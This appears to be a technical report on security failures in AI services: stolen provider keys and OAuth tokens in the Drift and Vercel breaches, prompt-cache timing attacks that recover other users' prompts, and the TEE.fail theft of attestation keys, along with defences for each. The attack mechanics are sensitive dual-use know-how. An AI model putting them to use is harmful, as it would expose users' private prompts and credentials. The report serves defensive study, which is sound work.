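Services that store many customers' keys are attractive targets. After Northflank was breached in October, customers reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. The same month, the coding tool OpenCode said a breach of its Console service might have exposed AI provider keys belonging to 1.4% of users (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026).

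### Assistants with access to other accounts

A stolen model key mainly costs its owner money, unless it also gives access to stored files or conversations. A stolen token for someone's mailbox or customer records exposes that data.

Most assistants get these tokens through OAuth, the system behind the screens that ask a user to let one app access another. When the employee at the law firm clicks "Allow", the email provider gives the assistant an access token, so the assistant never needs the employee's password. This token often expires after about an hour. Many assistants also store a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens for months without another login. The refresh token lets an assistant sort email overnight, but it also lets a thief who copies it avoid the password and two-factor checks.

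Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, held access tokens for its customers. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Attackers stole the tokens from Drift's cloud environment and used them to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google's investigators estimated that the campaign might have affected more than 700 organisations.

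With each token, the attackers could read the records that its customer had let Drift access. For many customers, these included support cases in which people had pasted passwords and access keys. The attackers searched the exported data for such secrets, and the internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data stolen from it. Some Drift tokens also gave access to email in a small number of Google accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. This stopped further exports with those tokens but also disconnected every customer that relied on the integration.

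The Drift attackers used many customers' tokens directly, while the breach at the hosting platform Vercel spread from one employee's token. The employee had used a work account to sign up for Context.ai's AI office assistant and had granted it access, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer.

Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. An attacker then obtained OAuth tokens belonging to some of the assistant's users. The attacker used the Vercel employee's token to take over their Google work account, and used that account to enter their Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables (Vercel, 2026).

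Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts, but has not published a total. It also warned that the compromise of Context.ai's app might affect hundreds of users at many organisations.

Context.ai found an intrusion in March, hired investigators and shut down the affected cloud environment. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that tokens had probably been stolen. Shutting down the servers doesn't cancel copied tokens, because Google decides whether a token for a Google account still works. A company that stores tokens for other services needs, before it has a breach, a list of them and a quick way to revoke them all.

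Vercel let customers mark individual variables as sensitive, and that was the protection that held. People can't read a sensitive value after saving it, so customers who need the original must keep a copy elsewhere. Vercel has since strengthened its defaults, which helps customers who would not have changed the setting themselves.

### Short-lived credentials for a particular program

Many of the stolen credentials were useful because they worked for a long time and in anyone's hands. A service can instead issue a credential when a program needs it, based on the program's identity:

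1. The platform running the program gives it a signed statement of which program it is. The statement expires within minutes.
2. The program sends the statement to a token service, for example at a cloud provider.
3. The token service checks the signature and looks up what the program may do.
4. It issues a credential that expires after perhaps an hour.

The program no longer has to store a permanent access key. If the malicious LiteLLM package had stolen only one-hour cloud credentials, those taken in the first three hours would have expired before the attacker began testing logins. But the malware also installed a back door, so computers that were still infected could have supplied new ones. METR's attacker also had lasting access to a machine, so short-lived credentials would not have fully helped until METR found and shut it down.

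After the March attack, LiteLLM began replacing its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones, according to its *security townhall updates*. This makes it harder to publish from outside the release system with a copied credential. In October, the attacker controlled the release system, which had permission to publish. LiteLLM has since also replaced its stored signing key with "keyless" signing, in which the release system gets a temporary signing credential based on its identity, but an attacker who takes over that system could still obtain a genuine signature.

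The remaining trust roots are the platform that identifies programs and the service that issues credentials. An attacker who can change the rules there can give any program access. A long outage of the issuing service would also cut programs off, as with short-lived certificates inside a cluster.

### Tokens for one task

A credential can also be limited to one job. Suppose the law firm's employee asks an assistant to summarise this week's emails from one client. The assistant requests a token for that task. The token service checks that the employee has agreed to the task, then issues a token that gives read access to only those emails for ten minutes. The email service checks these limits on every request, so nobody can use the token to open other messages or send any.

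LiteLLM's Agent Platform shows how much narrowly scoped tokens can help. If the attacker had held a token that could only propose changes to one repository, they could not have turned off the approval rules or published a release from the owner's account. Similarly, a token limited to a single Drift chat might have exposed only one customer's record, while the stored tokens allowed bulk exports.

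Someone still has to decide which tokens the assistant may request. If Drift's servers could request a new token for any customer's data at any time, an attacker who controlled those servers could do the same. To prevent that, the token service would have to check each request against something the attacker couldn't change, such as the user's approval on a separate device. For work that runs overnight, the user has to approve a standing rule in advance, and that rule should limit which records the assistant can read and how many.

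The token service therefore remains a trust root, along with the system that records users' approvals. Services must also support narrow permissions. If an email provider offers only "read all mail", the assistant can't ask for less. If users have to approve every small step, they will probably start clicking "Allow" without reading.

### Tokens that only one client can use

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's advice after the Microsoft breach included binding tokens so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere. One method uses a second secret that never leaves the client:

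1. The client creates a pair of keys and sends the public one when it requests a token.
2. The token service puts a digest of that public key into the token.
3. For each request, the client signs the destination address and the time with its private key.
4. The receiving service checks that the signature matches the key named in the token and that the address is its own.

A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signatures needed to use it. Requiring signatures could have made many of the Drift and Context.ai tokens useless to the attackers if the vendors had kept the private keys out of their reach. Even if special hardware holds the private key, an attacker who controls the assistant's server can use the hardware to sign requests until someone shuts off that access.

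Binding would also have helped at Comet if the flaw worked as the fix suggests. Opik would have sent the wrong server a token and a signature containing that server's address, so a model provider would have rejected the signature. But providers would have to support binding in place of ordinary API keys.

If GitHub had bound the owner's token to the owner's laptop, LiteLLM could not have put that token into the Agent Platform. LiteLLM would have had to create a separate credential for the platform, which would have been a good time to limit that credential's permissions. Even with binding, the token service is still the trust root and could issue a valid token for an attacker's key.

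### Spending caps

To enforce a spending cap reliably, a gateway has to reserve money before it sends a request. It reserves its estimate of the answer's highest possible cost, and refuses the request if the remaining budget is too small. Once the answer arrives, the gateway deducts the actual cost and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget.

A gateway's budget check has to be fast. CrowdStrike, a security company, found a case with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Shivam, 2026, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*). If each request cost two cents, a gateway that updated its totals once a minute could let through about $2,000 of use on a $500 budget.

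A daily spending cap would have been the most direct way to reduce METR's loss. At $5,000 a day, three weeks of misuse would have cost at most $105,000, about a sixth of the actual amount. METR's own tests can be very large, so a low cap might interrupt research, while a cap high enough for the largest test would still let a thief spend a lot. A reasonable compromise is a low daily cap that staff can raise before a planned test. METR has since added spending alerts where providers allow them, but these help only if someone responds to them.

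A spending cap in the gateway does not limit an attacker who steals the real provider key and contacts the provider directly. The model provider should therefore enforce a second cap on the account, which makes the provider's billing system the trust root for that limit. Caps would not have helped Drift's or Vercel's customers, because those attackers were after data, which can be exported without using any model credits.

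### One gateway per tenant

A provider can also run a separate gateway for each customer:

1. Each tenant gets its own gateway program, with a separate database and encryption key.
2. The provider stores only that tenant's credentials there.
3. Network rules prevent the gateway from reaching any other tenant's database.
4. Administrators use separate credentials for each gateway.

The service in the earlier examples has 2,000 tenants. If each supplies keys for four model providers, one shared gateway holds 8,000 keys, while a separate gateway for each tenant holds only four. Separate gateways would have limited a single attack through LiteLLM's database flaw, or the flaws that Obsidian found, to one tenant's keys, although an attacker could repeat the attack on every gateway within reach. Separate token stores and servers could have limited the damage to Drift's customers in the same way,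 if an attacker who entered one couldn't use its administration system to reach the others.

The malicious LiteLLM release would have crossed these boundaries if all 2,000 gateways had installed it automatically. Updating 20 gateways first and waiting a day would have limited exposure to those 20, provided that someone detected the malware before the other updates began. The provider's deployment system is still a trust root because it can change every gateway, and so is the source of the provider's software.

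The provider must also run 2,000 programs and databases instead of a few shared ones. If each gateway needs half a gigabyte of memory, all the gateways together need about a terabyte, even when most are idle. Separate gateways may not justify that much memory for small tenants, so the provider could have those tenants share gateways and give separate ones to the customers with the most sensitive credentials.

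Separate provider accounts for each tenant make billing and revocation easier, but the gateway has to keep each conversation on the right account. In February 2026, LiteLLM users found that some OpenAI conversations failed when the gateway sent the next request through a different organisation's key. OpenAI encrypts part of each of these conversations for the organisation that started it, so another organisation's key can't continue the conversation.

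Customers can also run the software themselves, which keeps their credentials off the vendor's servers but leaves them responsible for securing it. The standard installations of open-source Opik have no login, as Brinsa points out, so anyone who can reach one over the network can change its provider settings. A customer that leaves such an installation open to the internet doesn't share a gateway with other customers, but its keys still aren't effectively protected.

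## Shared prompt caches: how text can leak between users without a stolen key

Each user of an AI service can have a separate login and a separately encrypted connection, but the model server has to decrypt all their prompts to process them. To save time, it often keeps results from one prompt and reuses them for the next. This reuse can let an attacker with only an ordinary account find out what another user wrote. One popular program even allowed an ordinary account to load another client's saved conversation.

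### Why a model server keeps a KV cache

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. These keys are unrelated to encryption keys. The server stores the keys and values in the GPU's memory as the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token of the answer.

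A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the tokens before it. If two prompts begin with the same 1,000 tokens, the server can compute the keys and values for those tokens once and use them for both prompts. If the first token differs, the server can't reuse anything, even if the rest of the text is identical.

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, does this in blocks of 16 tokens, as Sun and Xiao explain in *Where the Savings Go* (2026). It computes a label for each block from the block's tokens and the label of the block before, so a label stands for the whole text up to that point. When a new prompt arrives, the server looks up its labels one by one, reuses the stored results up to the first label it can't find, and computes the rest. Providers describe keeping cached text for between about five minutes and 24 hours.

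Many prompts start the same way because an application usually puts its own instructions, the system prompt, before each user's question, and a chat program often resends the whole conversation with each new message. On the GPU that Sun and Xiao used for most of their tests, reusing 1,024 tokens saved 68 milliseconds, and reusing 4,096 saved about 300 milliseconds.

### What a fast first word reveals

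Suppose the law firm's employee pastes a merger agreement of about 4,000 tokens into the assistant. The firm started from a public template, and the buyer's name is in the first line. An attacker at another company has the same template and suspects one of three buyers. The attacker sends the template three times, with a different buyer's name each time, and measures how long the first word of the answer takes to arrive.

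| Buyer named in the attacker's copy | Time to the first word |
|---|---|
| Company A | 400 milliseconds |
| Company B | 100 milliseconds |
| Company C | 400 milliseconds |

The fast reply suggests that someone recently sent the agreement with Company B's name in it. The attacker hasn't seen the employee's prompt and doesn't know who sent it, but has confirmed a guess that could be worth a lot of money.

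The guess has to match the cached prompt from the first token. If the employee had typed "Please check this" above the agreement, all three replies would have been slow. The attacker also gets only one reliable test of each guess, because testing a guess puts its text into the cache and makes the next reply fast even if the guess was wrong.

### Recovering prompts one token at a time

An attacker who can test a guess about a whole document may also be able to test guesses about the next word. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an attack that recovers a prompt this way, token by token. They assumed an attacker with an ordinary account who knows the server's default settings and how the model splits text into tokens, which providers usually publish. The attacker runs a second language model to suggest likely next tokens.

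They tested SGLang, another open-source serving program, which moved requests to the front of the queue if more of their text was already in the cache. The order of the replies therefore showed which guess was right, so the attack didn't need precise timing.

The team ran Llama 2 13B, an openly available model, on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. The figures are averages over three sets of prompts.

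| What the attacker knew beforehand | Prompts recovered fully or partly | Share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | 95% | 81% |
| The template, but not the details the user filled in | 99% | 99% |
| The user's input and the answer, but not the template | 98% | 91% |

The 95% in the first row includes many partial recoveries. One collection came from a prompt marketplace and had irregular wording. Without background knowledge, the attack recovered only 56 of those 180 prompts in full. A rare word can stop the attack because each guess builds on the ones before. One word fragment, "Frank", took 4,093 requests to find without background knowledge and 24 with it.

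Users of the same application are more exposed to one another because they all know its template. For a fitness prompt with blanks for gender, age, weight and height, the attack needed only 60 requests to recover all four values.

These results come from tests with one other user. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues added simulated users who each sent 40 requests every three hours. The attack recovered nearly whole prompts with up to 200 users. With more users, it recovered progressively less because new requests pushed the victim's text out of the GPU's memory. Two hundred such users send about three requests every four seconds, which is not much traffic for a commercial service.

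The researchers told SGLang's developers, OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic about the attack. By the time of publication, ByteDance had acknowledged the leak. The researchers had tested the attack only on their own server. On a public cloud, an attacker's request may go to a different GPU from the victim's and miss the victim's cached text. The researchers left that problem for later work.

### Seven providers shared caches between customers in 2024

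Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested real services. In September and October 2024 they checked 17 providers, using accounts they controlled as both victim and attacker:

1. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could plausibly have sent.
2. The attacker's account sent a prompt that began with the same 4,750 letters and measured the time to the first token.
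3. For comparison, the team also timed new random prompts that could not be in the cache.
4. They collected 250 timings of each kind and reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

Researchers tested for prompt caching first with a single account as both victim and attacker, then with two accounts in the same organisation, and finally with unconnected accounts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers.

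| Provider | Model | Who shared the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, Perplexity, Replicate | Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | All customers |
| OpenAI, Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All customers |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organisation |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation |

The model in the second row turns text into numbers for search programs. The results in the last two rows matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, so the team didn't count them as security flaws.

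The test can miss a cache. DeepSeek had one and reported its use in each reply, but the test found no difference in response times. The test worked well on prompts longer than roughly 1,000 tokens but became no better than guessing as prompts got very short.

Gu and colleagues also tried to recover unknown text and failed. They couldn't reliably detect when one more token matched, and they couldn't repeat a measurement because the first attempt had put their own guess in the cache. They thought that forms with known wording and a few private blanks might be easier to attack, and Wu and colleagues' results with known templates support this.

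The team reported its findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, including ending cache sharing between organisations and updating their documentation. OpenAI's fix for the embedding model is the only one the paper attributes to a particular company.

Two years later, the documented rules are stricter. Sun and Xiao consulted the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks in October 2026 and report that commercial services now limit a cache to one organisation, workspace or account. Customers can also test this cheaply themselves, since Gu and colleagues' most expensive test of a chat model cost $8.44.

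### Loading someone else's conversation with a valid key

A timing attack can only confirm a guess, but in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) found a flaw that let an attacker read another user's conversation. They studied llama.cpp, a program that runs openly available models on one's own hardware. A small office might set it up for its staff.

The program has an option to save a conversation's KV cache to disk and load it later, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation. With this option on, the server required a valid API key before loading anything, but it didn't check whether the saved conversation belonged to the client requesting it.

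In each trial, one client saved a conversation that contained a random secret, and another client with a different valid key asked the server to restore the conversation. The server restored it in all 200 trials, 50 with each of four models.

The second client then asked the model to continue the conversation, and the model repeated the secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen repeated it every time, Nvidia's Nemotron in 25 of 50 trials, and Microsoft's Phi-4 only once. Phi-4's low rate gave its users little protection, though, because the attacker had already loaded the conversation and could have tried other questions.

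Ibrahim and colleagues also measured the timing leak on their own servers. With Qwen, the first token took an average of 47 milliseconds when the prompt's opening was cached and 1,150 when it wasn't. Over a real internet connection, each model's cached and uncached replies were still completely distinguishable in 50 measurements of each kind.

| | Timing leak | Missing ownership check |
|---|---|---|
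| What the users share | Stored results for matching text | A store of saved conversations |
| What the attacker needs | An ordinary account and a guess at the text | A valid key and a way to name the saved conversation |
| What the attacker gets | A sign that someone recently sent that text | The conversation's stored state, and often its text |
| What prevents it | Separate caches | A check of who saved the conversation |

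Both failures happen after the server has decrypted the text, so a separate, stronger encryption key for each client would not have helped.

For the ownership check, the server records which client saved each conversation and refuses requests for it from anyone else. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to outside tools, recommends that every internal component, including the cache, check which tenant a request belongs to before returning data. This adds one lookup per request, which is negligible next to the work of running a model. The check doesn't stop the timing leak, because a timing attacker never asks for anyone else's data.

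On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone could reach over the internet. They didn't try the attack on these servers, and the count doesn't show how many had the save option on.

Text can also stay in the server's ordinary memory. After 12 clients had used the same server program one after another, the researchers found readable prompts from 11 of them still in memory. Other clients can't read this memory, but an attacker who breaks into the machine would get old prompts as well as current ones. Erasing some of the copies reduced the readable text by 69%, but traces of all 11 clients remained because the program copies each prompt in many places. Clearing the KV cache itself changed response times by less than 0.6%. Apple's Private Cloud Compute aims to keep no user data after a request.

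### A separate cache for each tenant

The surest defence against timing leaks is to stop the server from reusing one tenant's results for another. It doesn't need separate machines for this. vLLM has accepted a secret value called a salt with each request since version 0.9, according to Addagada's *Governing the KV Cache* (2026). It works like this:

1. The service creates a long random salt for each tenant and keeps it secret.
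2. When a prompt arrives, the gateway checks who sent it and attaches that tenant's salt.
3. The server mixes the salt into the label of the first block. Every later label depends on the one before, so all of them change.
4. When two tenants send the same text, the labels differ and the server finds no match.

The gateway has to choose the salt, because if clients could supply their own, an attacker who learned the law firm's salt could test guesses against the firm's cache. A salt doesn't encrypt the cache, so it doesn't protect any tenant from an attacker who takes over the server.

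Every component that stores cached results must use the salt. Sun and Xiao cite a case in which a shared storage layer omitted the salt from its labels, so response times again revealed matches between tenants.

The example service has 1,000,000 sessions a day and 2,000 tenants of equal size. The number of sessions an attacker can test guesses against depends on who shares the cache and how long text stays in it.

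| Who shares a cache | Other people's sessions, text kept 5 minutes | Other people's sessions, text kept 24 hours | Possible attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | About 3,500 | 1,000,000 | Any customer |
| One tenant | About 2 | 500 | Someone in the same organisation |
| One user | 0 | 0 | None |

Giving each tenant a separate cache is enough for most companies, though employees within a company can still test guesses about the chief executive's prompts. Gu and colleagues suggest that companies worried about this create separate organisations for different groups of staff.

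A gateway can undo this separation by sending all its customers' prompts through one account, because the provider then treats them as a single customer and lets them share a cache. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) investigated whether this happens at OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. Sun and Xiao report that they and others, including Fahey, have seen such services merge their customers' identities. They recommend that the gateway pass on a separate label for each customer and that the provider use it in the salt, because the provider can't otherwise tell the customers apart.

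### What separate caches cost

Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that 25.5% of the text in a collection of real chats could be reused between users, but only 7.1% within one user's own prompts. In a collection of prompts for many different tasks, the figures were 63.1% and zero. Gu and colleagues had expected much less overlap between users. They thought a separate cache for each user would keep most of the speed advantage, because two people rarely send the same long opening.

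With a separate cache for each user, the first token took 2.3 to 8.9% longer to arrive on Llama 2 13B and 8.3 to 38.9% longer on the 70B version. The larger model does more work per token, so repeating that work adds more delay. If a reply normally starts after half a second, a 38.9% increase adds about a fifth of a second.

A company whose staff mostly ask about their own documents would lose little from cache isolation, particularly if the whole company shares one cache as a single tenant. An application that puts the same long instructions before thousands of users' short questions would lose much more.

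Separate caches also take more memory, because the server may store the same text several times. Wu and colleagues report that the KV cache takes roughly one megabyte per token, so a system prompt of 2,000 tokens takes about 2 gigabytes. Separate copies for 20 tenants on one GPU would fill 40 gigabytes, half the memory of the GPU in their tests. With less room for conversations, the server has to delete cached text sooner or process fewer requests at once. These totals are estimates rather than measurements, and many newer models store much less per token.

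### Sharing only harmless text

Some of the added delay comes from isolating text that nobody needs to hide, such as a public system prompt. Chu and colleagues' design, SafeKV, keeps new text private until a detector classifies it as harmless, then shares it between users. It cut the added delay from 50.4% to 11.7% on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to a summary in Abu Bakar's *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026). It also blocked more than 94% of attacks on average. That rate would be poor for a strict security barrier, but a provider might accept it if the alternative is a cache that everyone shares.

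*CachePrune* (2026), by many of the researchers who wrote *I Know What You Asked*, makes the same kind of choice for smaller pieces of text. According to Sun and Xiao, at its strictest setting it shares only fixed system prompts and documents an application has looked up.

An attacker can infer what a user privately asked from which public documents an assistant retrieves. Sun and Xiao set up an assistant that looks up Wikipedia passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. An attacker who knew when the victim had asked a question guessed which of four passages the assistant had retrieved first. The guess was right in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% on one at half its capacity, compared with 25% by chance. The passages are public, but a patient may not want others to know which disease they looked up.

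A system prompt that precedes every question is a better candidate for sharing, since finding it in the cache reveals nothing about any one user. The application's owner should still have to agree, because some companies treat their prompts as trade secrets. A short list of approved texts is safer than a detector, which will sometimes misclassify a private sentence as harmless.

### Why delaying the answer doesn't hide a match

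A provider might prefer to keep one shared cache and hide the speed difference. Gu and colleagues suggested delaying fast replies to match slow ones, which would still save computing time. Sun and Xiao showed that this saving then becomes visible elsewhere.

A model server works in short steps and can process only a limited number of tokens in each. If one request skips 1,024 tokens because they are already in the cache, every request behind it moves forward in the queue. In one test, all 16 requests behind such a match finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker who submits a guess at another user's text can therefore queue several more requests behind it and time those to learn whether the guess matched, even if the server delays the reply to the guess itself.

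Sun and Xiao measure the attacker's success as an "advantage", the probability that the attacker answers "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of the same answer when it isn't. Answering at random scores 0 and a perfect method scores 1. The attacker still scored 0.96 to 0.99 when the server perfectly disguised the reply to the guess.

Random delays on every reply work only if they are long. To reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time the cache saved, or between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply. At the upper end, the service would be much slower than if it had no cache.

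The two researchers also proved that in any design where customers get faster answers because of other customers' text, they can learn something about that text from the speed. A provider can in principle prevent the leak completely and still save computing work, but then only the provider benefits. A provider that wants strict separation therefore gains little from disguising a shared cache and should use separate caches.

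### How well timing attacks work on busy services

Heavy traffic makes response times vary more, which should hide a difference of a few dozen milliseconds between cached and uncached responses. Abu Bakar tested this on a vLLM server while real users were also sending it requests. The difference between average cached and uncached times, divided by how much the times varied, fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two extra programs began sending requests. Going from two programs to eight made no statistically clear difference.

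In the same work, Abu Bakar also measures the chance that a cached reply comes back faster than an uncached one, where 50% means the attacker learns nothing. The chance was 65% with the server's normal traffic and 53% to 57% with moderate to heavy extra load. Abu Bakar concludes that tests on quiet servers can overstate the danger, but doesn't recommend relying on traffic as a defence.

Sun and Xiao's results show why that would be risky. They replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on a test server and tried to detect a 1,024-token text. With the server at a quarter or half capacity, timing the response to the guess itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19, so they too found direct timing weak under load. But when they watched the requests queued behind the guess, a single attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98.

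| Test with a 1,024-token text, at a quarter to half of capacity | Advantage |
|---|---|
| One server, timing the guess itself | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| One server, watching the requests behind it | At least 0.98 |
| Four servers, each prompt sent to the one with the best match | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Four servers used in turn | 0.02 to 0.11 |

Using servers in turn, the defence in the last row, also makes honest users miss the cached text about three times in four. With one server at three quarters of capacity, the attacker's advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98 for the text lengths tested, often because the server had already deleted the victim's text to make room. A provider that promises to keep cached text for a fixed time removes that obstacle for the attacker.

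Attackers who have to try many guesses also have to contend with false matches. In trials at up to half of capacity, Sun and Xiao's method wrongly reported a match in only one of 782 attempts where there was none, but given the number of trials, the true rate could be as high as 0.61%. At that rate, a reported match would be right 62% of the time if one guess in 100 is in the cache, but only 14% of the time if one in 1,000 is. The attack therefore suits narrow questions, such as which of three companies is the buyer, far better than a search through everything people might have typed.

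It's unclear how well the newer method would work on a commercial service, because Sun and Xiao didn't test one and don't know how providers set their step sizes, distribute requests or delete old text. Gu and colleagues detected cached prompts on commercial services in 2024, but they used 250 measurements of each kind and didn't recover any unknown text.

OpenAI closed its leak after the audit, and Fireworks and vLLM both cite timing attacks in their documentation as a reason to separate caches. If the cache is correctly separated, an outsider learns nothing about the firm's prompts from cache timing, even when the server has little other traffic. Colleagues in the same organisation could still test guesses about the prompts, and so could strangers who use the same gateway if it merges its customers into one account.

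## The TEE.fail attack: one stolen hardware key and what it can impersonate

Separate caches stop customers from learning about one another's prompts, but whoever runs the server can still read all of them. Providers use confidential computing to shut out the operator too, and clients check that it is in place through signed statements called attestations. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a single Intel server could steal the key used to sign attestations and then sign false ones for any computer.

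### How a client decides to trust a server

Suppose the law firm's assistant runs on servers with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose memory the processor encrypts. Before the employee's laptop sends a contract, it asks for an attestation:

1. The laptop sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The processor puts that number in a statement, together with a digest of the software it loaded into the virtual machine. Engineers call this digest a measurement. The statement usually also identifies a public key that the virtual machine created.
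3. The server signs the statement with its attestation key.
4. It sends the laptop the statement and a chain of certificates. The server's certification key vouches for its attestation key, and Intel vouches for the certification key.
5. The laptop checks that the certificates lead to Intel, that the measurement matches software it trusts, and that the random number is its own.
6. If everything matches, the laptop encrypts the contract so that only the holder of the virtual machine's private key can read it.

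*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same three checks as step 5 and notes that the evidence is only as strong as the hardware and the manufacturer's attestation system. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues explain in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that in Intel's system, one protected program creates the attestation key and another certifies it.

This statement doesn't cover the GPU, which does most of the model's computation. Nvidia has therefore offered a confidential mode since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia publishes few details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) pieces together how the mode works. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU produces its own signed report. The GPU and the virtual machine also agree on a shared secret and derive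 keys from it to encrypt the data passing between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also encrypts the links between GPUs.

To verify a GPU's report, a client traces its certificates back to Nvidia, checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and compares the GPU's firmware with Nvidia's reference values, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. But the GPU's confidential mode requires a CPU that supports confidential computing. The virtual machine on that CPU sets up the GPU and holds every prompt before the GPU receives it, so *C8s* (2026) calls the CPU the trust anchor for the pair.

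### Three secrets and their reach

A service that runs on confidential servers depends on memory keys, certification keys and the manufacturer's root key. Suppose the service from the earlier examples spreads its 1,000,000 daily sessions evenly over 1,000 such servers, with one virtual machine on each.

| Secret the thief has | What the thief can do | Sessions within reach each day |
|---|---|---|
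| Memory key of one virtual machine | Decrypt that machine's memory, if the thief can also capture it | 1,000 |
| One server's certification key | Sign false statements for any computer | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Intel's root key | Create certificates for servers that don't exist | Up to 1,000,000, plus those of other services that rely on Intel |

Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary memory key. Intel (2026) explains that the processor's basic memory key combines a secret unique to the chip with a value that changes when the machine restarts. A thief with one memory key therefore learns nothing about other servers.

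The certification key reaches much further because clients worldwide accept its signatures. The figure of 1,000,000 is based on clients accepting any genuine Intel server and the attacker being able to direct their traffic. A stolen root key would be worse still. Its holder could put any server's identity in a new certificate, so even a list of approved servers might not help.

### What the researchers took, and from which machines

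A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device between a server's processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. They also controlled the server's operating system, as a host normally does. They built the device for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

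The team tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. They extracted certification keys from the Intel machines, even though Intel's own checks rated them fully up to date. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms.

On the AMD machine, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding was on, but it hides encrypted memory from the host's software, not from a device on the memory connection. The team doesn't report stealing AMD's attestation key. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's systems keep their attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of device can reach them. The AMD result therefore shows that a host can steal secrets from a machine it holds, while on Intel an attacker can also forge attestation statements.

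Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared weeks before. Both targeted SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs, on third-generation Xeon servers with an earlier type of memory. WireTap used a device that only recorded memory traffic, while Battering RAM used one that redirected memory addresses, which let the attacker read and change protected data. According to Intel (2025), either method could expose SGX attestation keys. Newer Xeons have an optional integrity mode that gives some protection against redirected addresses, but it doesn't stop a device that only records traffic. TEE.fail was the first of these attacks to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

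### Why encrypted memory gave the key away

TEE.fail exploits how Intel and AMD use AES, the cipher that encrypts the memory. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text. An observer can recognise repeats and, with enough knowledge of what the software is doing, work out what they stand for. The researchers didn't need to break AES or have the memory key.

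If an office sends its staff one of two coded messages every evening, one for "open tomorrow" and one for "closed", a neighbour who compares the messages with what happens the next morning will soon know what each one means without learning the code. A longer encryption key wouldn't help, because the messages would still repeat.

Intel acknowledges this limit in its April 2026 technical paper. According to the paper, the encryption keeps data confidential only from someone who sees the encrypted text once, for example by removing the memory from a switched-off machine. Someone who watches the text change can build a dictionary.

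Intel had avoided the problem in its earlier SGX for personal computers, which varied the encryption with every write. But that design supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and Intel wanted up to a terabyte on servers. The old approach scales badly. For example, if the processor stored an eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, the counters would take up an extra 12.5%, or 128 gigabytes for a terabyte of memory. The processor would also have to fetch, update and protect those counters.

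### How a local theft gains remote reach

Chuang and colleagues used the stolen certification key to approve attestation keys they had made themselves. They could then use any computer to sign any statement they liked.

Suppose an attacker does the same, and the law firm's laptop connects to the attacker's unprotected server. The server sends a statement with the expected measurement, the laptop's random number and a public key whose private half the attacker holds. The certificates lead to Intel and all the laptop's checks succeed, so it encrypts the contract with a key that lets the attacker read it.

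The attacker needs physical access to only one server, which can be their own. After extracting its key, they can deceive clients anywhere over the internet. Signatures made with the stolen key are valid, as were those on the login tokens that Storm-0558 forged with Microsoft's key.

The attacker still has to receive the client's connection. A dishonest host already does, as does anyone who joins an open network that assigns work to every machine with a valid statement. An outsider who targets a well-known cloud service must also redirect the traffic. If the client also checks the service's ordinary TLS certificate, the attacker has to get past that check too.

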